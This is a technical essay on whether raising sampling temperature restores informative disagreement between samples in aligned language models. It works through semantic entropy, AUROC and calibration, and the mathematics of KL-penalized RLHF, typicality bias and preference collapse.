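# Whether raising sampling temperature restores informative disagreement in aligned language models

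## Sampling temperature, disagreement between samples, and alignment training

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of each word is. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question, while at a high temperature its answers vary. This variation can warn readers of errors. If a model names five different years for the same battle, at least four are wrong, and a reader who sees all five knows not to rely on any one of them. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to remove this variation, even on questions the model gets wrong, so readers lose the warning. Raising the temperature makes the answers differ again.

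### From token scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which in some current models runs to 131,072 entries. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a divisor. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give it, a token i with score u_i gets the probability

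p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities come out as follows.

| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
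| 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Sampling temperature T raises each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. When T is below 1, this operation is called sharpening. Temperature changes the ratios between the probabilities but keeps the tokens in the same order. If the leading token is 2.72 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 1, it is 7.39 times as likely at T = 0.5 (the square of 2.72) and 1.65 times as likely at T = 2 (the square root). As T approaches 0, the top token takes all the probability, and as T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*).

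A three-token vocabulary leaves out the long tail of unlikely tokens in a real one, which matters a good deal in practice. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) reports the probabilities for the word that completes a sentence about rainbows and the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" falls from 98.3% at T = 1 to 34.4% at T = 3. The combined probability of the six leading tokens falls from 99.9% to about 54%, so nearly half the probability at T = 3 is on tokens that shared about 0.1% at T = 1.

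### Truncation

Holtzman and colleagues called this region the "unreliable tail". It contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together turn up too often. They found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, a 2019 model, drifted into incoherence even at T = 1. Sampling software therefore usually deletes the unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest, using one of several rules for where to cut.

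Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when one token dominates and grows when many are plausible. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. Truncation removes fewer tokens when k or p is larger, or when the min-p fraction is smaller.

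The truncation rules behave quite differently at higher temperatures because the software usually applies the temperature before truncating. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, top-p sampling leaves "light" at 38.2% and still keeps "water", "sunshine" and "moisture". Min-p sampling keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%. Raising the temperature also enlarges the set of tokens that top-p keeps, but it doesn't change the top-k set because temperature does not reorder tokens. Two experiments that report the same temperature can therefore differ a lot in how random their samples are if they use different truncation rules.

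### Asking the same question several times

When a model has learned a fact, most of its probability should be on answers that state it, so repeated samples should mostly agree. If it hasn't learned the fact, the probability spreads over several plausible answers and the samples differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes G12D. Resampling exposes confabulations but not errors the model absorbed from its training data, such as common misconceptions, because those come out the same every time.

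Counting different answers is harder than it sounds, since the same answer can arrive in many wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings and one answer. Surface variation of this kind has to be told apart from sample disagreement, meaning differences in what the answers assert. The standard tool for doing so is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. The procedure has three steps:

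1. Sample several answers to the question from one model, typically ten.
2. Sort the answers into semantic clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and take the entropy of the resulting distribution over meanings.

In symbols, for a question x and clusters c,

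SE(x) = − Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the total probability of all answers in cluster c. Entropy here is the usual measure of spread. It is zero when one meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability divides among more meanings.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. In their first case, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. These answers all mean different things, so the entropy over strings and the semantic entropy are both 0.94. In the second case, "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" and the probabilities stay the same. The entropy over strings is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because it groups the two Paris answers into one cluster with probability 0.9. Most of the uncertainty in the second case is about how to phrase the answer.

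Some providers don't disclose token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues added a version of semantic entropy that estimates each cluster's probability by counting answers, which they report performs about as well as the original. If nine of ten answers share a meaning, their cluster gets a probability of 0.9. In both versions, semantic entropy is zero when all ten answers share a meaning. Liu (2026) stresses in *The Alignment Tax*, a single-author preprint, that this is true whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions on which all the answers share a meaning.

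The clustering step also introduces errors. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, their classifier matched 92.7% of the labels for one question set and 95.5% for another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the sampled answers dated the launch of a television service to either 1998 or 1 October 1998. Their method put the year and the full date in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

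Still, the basic idea works, at least on the models that Kuhn and colleagues tried. They sampled ten answers per trivia question from OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model, and counted an average of 3.89 distinct meanings where the model was wrong and 1.89 where it was right. Such a gap is usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.83, and the number of distinct meanings scored 0.79. However, OPT had not been trained as an assistant, and the temperature that Kuhn and colleagues chose affected the score.

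The samples used to measure uncertainty can be separate from the answer that the user reads. Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten samples at T = 1 with top-p and top-k truncation, then drew one more answer at T = 0.1 and graded it for accuracy. In principle, one could raise the temperature only for the uncertainty samples, without degrading the user's answer.

Token entropy, which can be measured from a single answer, is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, averaged over the answer. It reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts, and it can be above zero even when every sample gives the same answer. It also responds less directly to temperature than one might expect because, as Moslonka and colleagues point out, common software reports token probabilities at T = 1 regardless of the sampling temperature.

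### What alignment training does to the distribution

Alignment training changes the model's underlying distribution, which temperature and truncation then reshape during sampling. It starts from a base model, which has gone through only pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The model learns to respond to instructions by imitating example answers written by people or other models.

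In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers from the model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the full procedure to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for the example answers and 33,000 for the rankings. The procedure generally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and one stated purpose is to keep the answers varied.

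*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains a model without a separate reward model. The method uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, replaces the human preference.

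Models that have been through these stages tend to give less varied output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an openly released model family, on 15 tasks. The versions with the full sequence of training gave less varied answers than the base model, and the training data affected which stage reduced variety most. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers that training had removed, which are not worth restoring for their own sake.

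Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, dispute that the narrowing originates in alignment. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they tested. The tuned model nonetheless favoured one image for four of the five topics, comparing time to a river, for instance. Adding one training example that likened time to a sandwich did not teach the model that comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still about rivers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it. They conclude that pretraining had already fixed the preferences and that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies them. Their tests concern open-ended writing, and it's unclear how far the result applies to factual questions. If it does, even perfectly reversing alignment training would restore less variety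 than people hope for.

### The question sets, and the question

Most of the measurements on factual and mathematical answers use one or more of these collections:

- TriviaQA: trivia questions, with reference answers that are mostly single words or short phrases.
- Natural Questions: real queries from Google Search. Its open version, NQ-Open, keeps those that a person can answer without a source text.
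- SQuAD: reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages. Uncertainty researchers sometimes withhold the passages to make the questions harder.
- TruthfulQA: factual questions that test whether answers are truthful, some of them selected adversarially against GPT-3.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems, which take several steps of working and end in one checkable answer.

The question is whether raising the temperature, or loosening the truncation, restores disagreement that tracks an aligned model's uncertainty, and how much this lowers answer quality. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a TriviaQA question in all ten samples at T = 1, and three other answers appear at T = 1.5. This disagreement helps identify the wrong answer if correct answers mostly stay the same at the higher temperature, but not if they vary just as readily or if the new samples are rewordings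 and broken sentences.

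## When disagreement between samples carries information

Disagreement between samples helps a reader detect errors only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. This can't be determined from a single question, so informative disagreement has to be defined over a set of questions with known answers.

For each question, take the answer that the user would see and mark it right or wrong. Then draw several samples and compute a disagreement score U, such as semantic entropy. Disagreement is informative on that set of questions if

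P(U_wrong > U_right) + ½ P(U_wrong = U_right) > 0.5

where U_wrong is the score of a randomly chosen question that the model got wrong, and U_right is the score of a randomly chosen question that it got right. The left-hand side is the AUROC, with ties counting half. Two more conditions apply to the samples. They have to differ in meaning, and they have to be readable answers to the question.

### Rewording and broken text

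Samples that differ only in wording don't meet the condition that they differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues measured how much this matters on 30 combinations of question sets and models. The models were all chat or instruction-tuned, had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and were sampled at T = 1. Entropy computed over strings predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings. The results also show that disagreement can still warn of errors after a model has been trained as an assistant.

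Semantic clustering doesn't remove all surface variation. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, report that standard entailment classifiers often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which splits one answer into two clusters, so they convert all numbers to digits before clustering. Some measures of diversity are based only on wording. When Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature, they measured diversity by how much the wording of the samples overlapped. Different wording often means a different answer on trivia questions with answers of a few words, but it doesn't necessarily when answers are longer.

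Broken text causes the opposite problem, because clustering treats it as disagreement in meaning. An answer that matches no existing cluster gets its own, and a garbled sentence matches nothing. Ten garbled samples would form ten clusters and have the highest semantic entropy that ten samples can produce, 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten coherent, conflicting answers would get the same score. Anyone who measures semantic entropy at a high temperature therefore has to check that the samples are still coherent answers.

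Garbled text could be more common on questions that the model gets wrong, which would raise the AUROC. But the reader would still have no rival answer to check, and the token entropy of one readable answer might provide the same signal.

### Four questions

Even coherent, real disagreement is useless if it is equally common for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers questions A and B correctly and C and D incorrectly, and we draw ten samples for each question. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs: C with A, C with B, D with A and D with B. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher semantic entropy, with a tie counting as half a pair.

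If ten samples split 6 to 4 between two meanings, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats. This calculation estimates each meaning's probability by counting answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) calls this the histogram estimator.

| Which questions split 6 to 4 | Entropy on A, B (right) | Entropy on C, D (wrong) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
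| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C only | 0, 0 | 0.67, 0 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1 |
| A only | 0.67, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 |

If every question went from no split to a split, the AUROC would stay at 0.5, because the reader would have no more reason to doubt C than A. Any measure of diversity would still show a large improvement, and the single-cluster rate would fall from 100% to zero. If only C splits, the two pairs with C are ranked correctly and the two with D are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.75. A split on A alone is worse than no disagreement, since it makes the reader doubt a correct answer.

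Real measurements fall between these cases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports one on TruthfulQA, with five samples per question at T = 0.7. Mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers (standard deviation 0.089) and 0.115 for incorrect ones (standard deviation 0.142). The two groups therefore overlapped heavily, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The paper attributes this to TruthfulQA's focus on common misconceptions, which models repeat with confidence.

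Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the entropy. They split 6 to 4 about 41% of the time if two answers are equally likely, and still about 9% of the time if one of them has a probability of 0.8. The true entropies in those cases are 0.69 and 0.50 nats, so a tie in the table could hide a real difference. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how uncertain each entropy value is and draw more samples where the uncertainty is high. They matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' method using 59% as many samples.

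### Discrimination and calibration

The AUROC measures discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every entropy in the table by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged. Calibration depends on the values themselves and requires a confidence between 0 and 1. A common choice is the share of samples in the largest semantic cluster, so a 6–4 split gives a confidence of 0.6. A model is calibrated if it gets 70% of the questions right when its confidence is 70%.

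The usual measure of miscalibration sorts questions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of questions in bin m, n is the total number of questions, and ECE is the expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. Lamb and colleagues use a variant that puts the same number of questions in every bin, because a bin with few questions gives a noisy estimate.

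A model can be well calibrated without having a high AUROC, and vice versa. Suppose a model gets one question right and one wrong, with a confidence of 0.5 in both answers. It is perfectly calibrated, since half its answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5. If its confidence is instead 0.9 in the wrong answer and 0.99 in the right one, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.945 and an accuracy of 50%.

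A measure that combines the two properties can give a better score to the model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.25 for that model and 0.405 for the one that ranks its answers perfectly.

The first example depends on the model having the same confidence in both answers. If a calibrated model's confidence varies between questions, the answers with higher confidence must be right more often, so its confidence helps at least a little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

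The property a system needs depends on how it uses the score. Farquhar and colleagues consider a system that declines to answer when semantic entropy is high, which requires discrimination. In the case where only C and D split, declining the two most uncertain questions would raise accuracy on the questions it answers from 50% to 100%. A system that shows users a confidence level such as "70% sure" also needs calibration.

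Raising the temperature can improve calibration without changing discrimination. If the overconfident model described earlier answers questions that each have only two possible answers, each a single token, its confidences of 0.9 and 0.99 become 0.75 and 0.91 at T = 2. Both are closer to the actual accuracy of 50%, but their order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Better calibration at a higher temperature is therefore no evidence that the samples have become more useful for identifying errors.

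Calibration is one reason to want a base model's disagreement back. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question at T = 1, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as good as large ones. Many of the assistant versions were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization.

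Their explanation starts from the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer to a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. It could improve its score by moving some probability away from that answer, and pretraining should find an improvement that simple. The model would need some internal estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to reach each answer. Training on preferences or rewards has a different objective, so this argument is no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

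Even base models lose calibration when they reason step by step. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but a substantial share of samples gave other answers. Restoring a base model's distribution perfectly would therefore restore too much disagreement on problems like these.

### The answer shown and the samples drawn

All of these scores depend on which answer is graded. Farquhar and colleagues grade a separate answer drawn at T = 0.1, so the user doesn't have to see the higher-temperature samples. This also makes comparisons between temperatures fairer. If the graded answer stays fixed while the sampling temperature rises, the same questions count as errors throughout, and any change in the AUROC must come from the disagreement scores.

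If the user instead sees one of the higher-temperature samples, raising the temperature changes the errors as well as the scores. For example, if the model starts to fail on some easy questions it used to get right, its samples on those questions will be scattered. These new errors are easy to detect, so the AUROC may rise even though the user gets worse answers.

Lamb and colleagues object that scoring a separately drawn answer is ad hoc, because semantic entropy describes the samples as a group and the shown answer may belong to a minority cluster or to none. They instead take the answer from the largest cluster, so that the confidence refers to the answer the user gets, and find that this generally improves discrimination. Their grading is fairly generous, since they compare up to four answers from the cluster with the reference and accept any match.

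Their approach makes sense for a finished system. But the largest cluster can change with the temperature, so keeping the shown answer fixed is the cleaner test of what a higher temperature adds.

### Ambiguous questions

Samples can also disagree because the question has several right answers. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" could refer to cricket, which England won, or rugby, which South Africa won. If a model gives each answer in half its samples, every sample is correct, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, slightly more than for the 6–4 split.

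Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from ambiguity or noise in the input, which a better model couldn't remove, and epistemic if it comes from what the model doesn't know. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to separate them by considering the possible interpretations of a question:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + H(Y | X, C)

The left side is the entropy of the answer Y to the question X. The first term on the right measures how much the answer depends on the interpretation C, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the interpretation is fixed. In the World Cup example, the samples would all agree if the question named the sport, so the second term is zero and all 0.69 nats come from the ambiguity.

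Semantic entropy measures only total uncertainty, and both Farquhar and colleagues and Ciosek and colleagues say they don't try to separate its sources. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates the task of detecting ambiguous questions, which it gives to a classifier, from the task of predicting errors, which it gives to other models. Semantic entropy is one of the inputs it considers.

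Ambiguity lowers the AUROC when it produces disagreement on questions that the model answers correctly. In the four-question example, if A is ambiguous and its samples split like those for C and D, the AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1. Ambiguity can also inflate the AUROC. If the answer key lists only England, a model that answers "South Africa" is marked wrong, and its high entropy counts as correctly predicting an error it didn't make. A higher temperature may well bring back readings of a question that alignment training had suppressed. Those readings could be useful to the person asking, but disagreement between them is not a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

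### The case for temperature

The argument for raising the temperature is that an aligned model may still hold information about its errors in probabilities too small for ten samples to reveal. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, again single tokens. The model gives a wrong answer to one question with probability 0.99 and a right answer to the other with probability 0.999999. At T = 1, all ten samples agree on the wrong answer about 90% of the time, so the two questions usually look the same. At T = 2, the probabilities fall to 0.909 and 0.999, so all ten samples agree on the wrong answer only 38% of the time but on the right one 99% of the time.

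Whether real models behave like this depends on four premises:

1. Alignment training only sharpened the base model's distribution.
2. Raising the temperature brings back different answers, and not just different wording.
3. The different answers appear mainly on questions that the model gets wrong.
4. The cost in quality is bearable.

If alignment training only sharpened the distribution by raising its probabilities to a power, a temperature equal to that power would undo it exactly. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so this premise would be false if alignment training had changed which answers a model prefers. It would also be false if different questions needed very different temperatures to recover the base model's probabilities. The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found is consistent with sharpening but doesn't establish it, because a model that had moved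 its probability to new answers could be just as overconfident. Even if the premise is false, raising the temperature could still produce informative disagreement, since the aligned model's own second choices might be informative, but there would be less reason to expect this.

The claim that a higher temperature brings back different answers would be wrong if raising the temperature barely lowered the single-cluster rate, or if the new clusters were garbled text or rewordings that the classifier hadn't matched. More varied stories or poems wouldn't support the claim. Liu similarly distinguishes the loss of stylistic variety, which earlier work studied as a problem of quality, from the case where all the samples share one meaning.

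The premise about wrong answers matters most, because without it the added disagreement doesn't warn of an error. It would be refuted if raising the temperature, with the shown answer kept fixed, increased disagreement without increasing the AUROC. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, in some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeats in every sample are wrong, so there are errors to find. But the premise also requires the alternatives to be closer in probability to the repeated answer on those questions than on the ones the model gets right, and they may not be when the error is a misconception learned from thousands of documents.

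Other models may have information that is missing from a single model's samples. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even in the 5% of cases where one model's samples showed the least uncertainty, disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. Raising a single model's sampling temperature can't add what other models have learned.

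Whether the drawbacks of high-temperature sampling are acceptable depends on who sees the samples. If users read them, they get less accurate and less coherent text, and raising the temperature doesn't help if quality becomes unacceptable before the disagreement becomes informative. If the samples are used only to measure uncertainty, the user's answer is unaffected, but each question requires ten extra generations, which Ciosek and colleagues call prohibitively expensive in many practical cases. Even modest drawbacks would be hard to justify if a signal that takes less compute, such as token entropy from a single answer, detected errors equally well.

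## Whether temperature can reverse what alignment training does

The usual training objective has a known optimum, so part of the first premise, that alignment training only sharpened the base model's distribution, can be settled mathematically.

### The distribution that training aims at

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback as

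J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model it started from, and r(y) is the reward for a whole answer y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

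Without the penalty, a model maximizes reward by putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that split the raters 51% to 49%. A model trained on reward alone would always give the first. Changing the temperature could not recover the second, because temperature raises each probability to a positive power before rescaling, which leaves a probability of zero at zero.

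With the penalty, the optimum is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes, is short:

1. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Substitute this into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
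3. The first term does not depend on π, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which means π = π\*.

Direct preference optimization has the same optimum because Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from this formula. Training may stop short of that optimum, so the formula describes the trained model only approximately.

### Heating the optimum

Applying a temperature T to whole answers gives

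π\*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) exp(r(y) / (βT))

Raising the temperature flattens both the reference distribution and the reward term. Recovering the reference would instead require dividing out only the reward term, exp(r(y)/β), which means knowing the reward of every answer. Korbak and colleagues describe the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In those terms, the aim is to remove the evidence, but a higher temperature weakens the prior and the evidence equally.

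For any two answers a and b, one can work out the temperature that would restore their original odds:

T_ab = 1 + [r(a) − r(b)] / [β log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))]

A single temperature restores the reference model's odds for every pair of answers only if differences in reward are proportional to differences in log-probability under the reference model. Two answers with equal rewards but different probabilities need T = 1, because training did not change their odds. If training reversed which of two answers is more likely, the required temperature T_ab is negative, which no sampler supports.

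Even a perfect reversal would not usually recover the base model, because the reference model in the standard procedure, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which also changes the distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. If the model is already too varied, a higher temperature would move it further from the target.

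Supervised fine-tuning can also raise the probability of answers that were unlikely under the base model. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked answer probabilities during fine-tuning and found that the model became increasingly likely to answer one question with the reference answer to another question in the training set. A higher temperature would make such answers more common, but they reflect the other training examples more than any uncertainty about the question.

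### When the reward favours typical text

One kind of reward does meet the condition for a single temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as more truthful. Taking the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, they split the reward into two parts:

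r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. They also include a noise term, which cancels because it depends only on the question. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y) / β)

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so training only sharpens the reference distribution by raising it to the power 1 + α/β. Sampling at temperature T = 1 + α/β exactly reverses this sharpening.

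Suppose the reference model gives three equally useful answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α is 0.15 and β is 0.1, so the power is 2.5. Raising each probability to that power gives 0.177, 0.049 and 0.018, which rescale to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07. Sampling at T = 2.5 returns the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The main evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for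 correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence, because those pairs could also differ in quality, and a good base model might assign better answers higher probability. The HelpSteer comparison has a milder version of the same problem, since two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity.

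The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, but the derivation of the temperature formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the estimates can't go directly into the formula. If raters respond to the average, then among answers of L tokens the power is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 2.14 for answers of five tokens and 1.03 for answers of 200. The right temperature would then depend on the length of the answer, and long answers would show almost no sharpening from this source.

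The assumption of equal usefulness suits jokes and stories better than facts, since a right answer is more useful than a wrong one. But training can only respond to differences that raters notice. If they can't tell which of two dates for a battle is correct, both dates may earn the same reward apart from the typicality term. Readers could well need a warning most on such questions, so the favourable case may still be relevant to factual errors. The HelpSteer data don't test this directly.

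Even pure sharpening can be too strong to undo in practice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts that call for an even choice between options. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts the gap in token scores exceeded 14 nats. A gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. At T = 2 the odds are still about 1,100 to 1, and reducing them to 9 to 1 would take a temperature of 6.4.

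### When the reward singles out one answer

Now suppose there is no typicality bias, but the reward multiplies the second answer's probability by 20 before normalization, which takes a reward advantage of only 0.3 when β = 0.1. The probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03. Sampling at T = 2.5 flattens them to 0.23, 0.61 and 0.16, but the second answer is still the most likely, whereas the first was the most likely under the reference model.

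| Effect of training on 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | At T = 1 | At T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening by the power 2.5 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Second answer multiplied by 20 | 0.07, 0.90, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.61, 0.16 |
| Both | 0.15, 0.84, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.59, 0.12 |

In the last row, T = 2.5 removes the sharpening but only reduces the reward's effect, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3.3. When the reward acts alone, no other temperature does better. Restoring the odds would take a different temperature for each pair of answers: −4.9 for the first and second, 1 for the first and third, and 8.4 for the second and third.

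The order of the answers after training is wrong only as a description of the reference model. If the second answer is correct, training has fixed an error, and raising the temperature partly brings the error back.

Even when the answers are ranked in the wrong order, their spread could still warn of errors, but it depends on the size of the reward. In the second row of the table, the entropy at T = 2.5 is 0.93 nats, close to the reference model's 1.03. If the reward had multiplied the second answer by 400 instead of 20, the entropy at the same temperature would be 0.55 nats. Two questions with equal entropy under the reference model can therefore get different scores. This would help detect errors if the reward model favors right answers over their rivals more strongly than it favors wrong ones. It would make errors harder to detect if fluent, confident mistakes get the largest rewards.

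### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues analyse the same optimum by comparing two answers at a time. The aligned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds from the reward. In the standard model of preferences, raters choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). When β = 1, the odds from the reward therefore equal the raters' odds.

If raters split 60–40 and the reference model splits 90–10, the aligned odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or about 93–7. The aligned model matches the raters only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. An answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability stays close to zero even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. Replacing the KL penalty with other standard divergences doesn't solve the problem, because the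 result still depends on the reference odds.

They drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how common lopsided odds are. The reference model's relative preference was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was more even. They suggest that length may be responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length, and two answers of different lengths can have extremely different probabilities. Lopsided odds between two long texts may therefore have more to do with length and wording than with what the texts say.

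Preference collapse doesn't by itself make a model narrower than its reference, though it is often used to explain lost variety. If raters are indifferent, the reward multiplies the reference model's odds by 1, so training changes nothing. If they split 40–60 against the reference model's favourite, the favourite's odds fall from 9 to 6, and the aligned model is more varied than the reference. Undoing that change would require lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.82.

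A small β amplifies the raters' preferences, because the formula raises their odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a 60–40 split contributes odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Suppose raters split 60–40 on two questions, and the reference model splits 90–10 on the first and 60–40 on the second.

| Reference model | Aligned model | Temperature that restores the reference | Aligned model at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
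| 90–10 | 99.8–0.2 | 2.8 | 65–35 |
| 60–40 | 98.9–1.1 | 11 | 61–39 |

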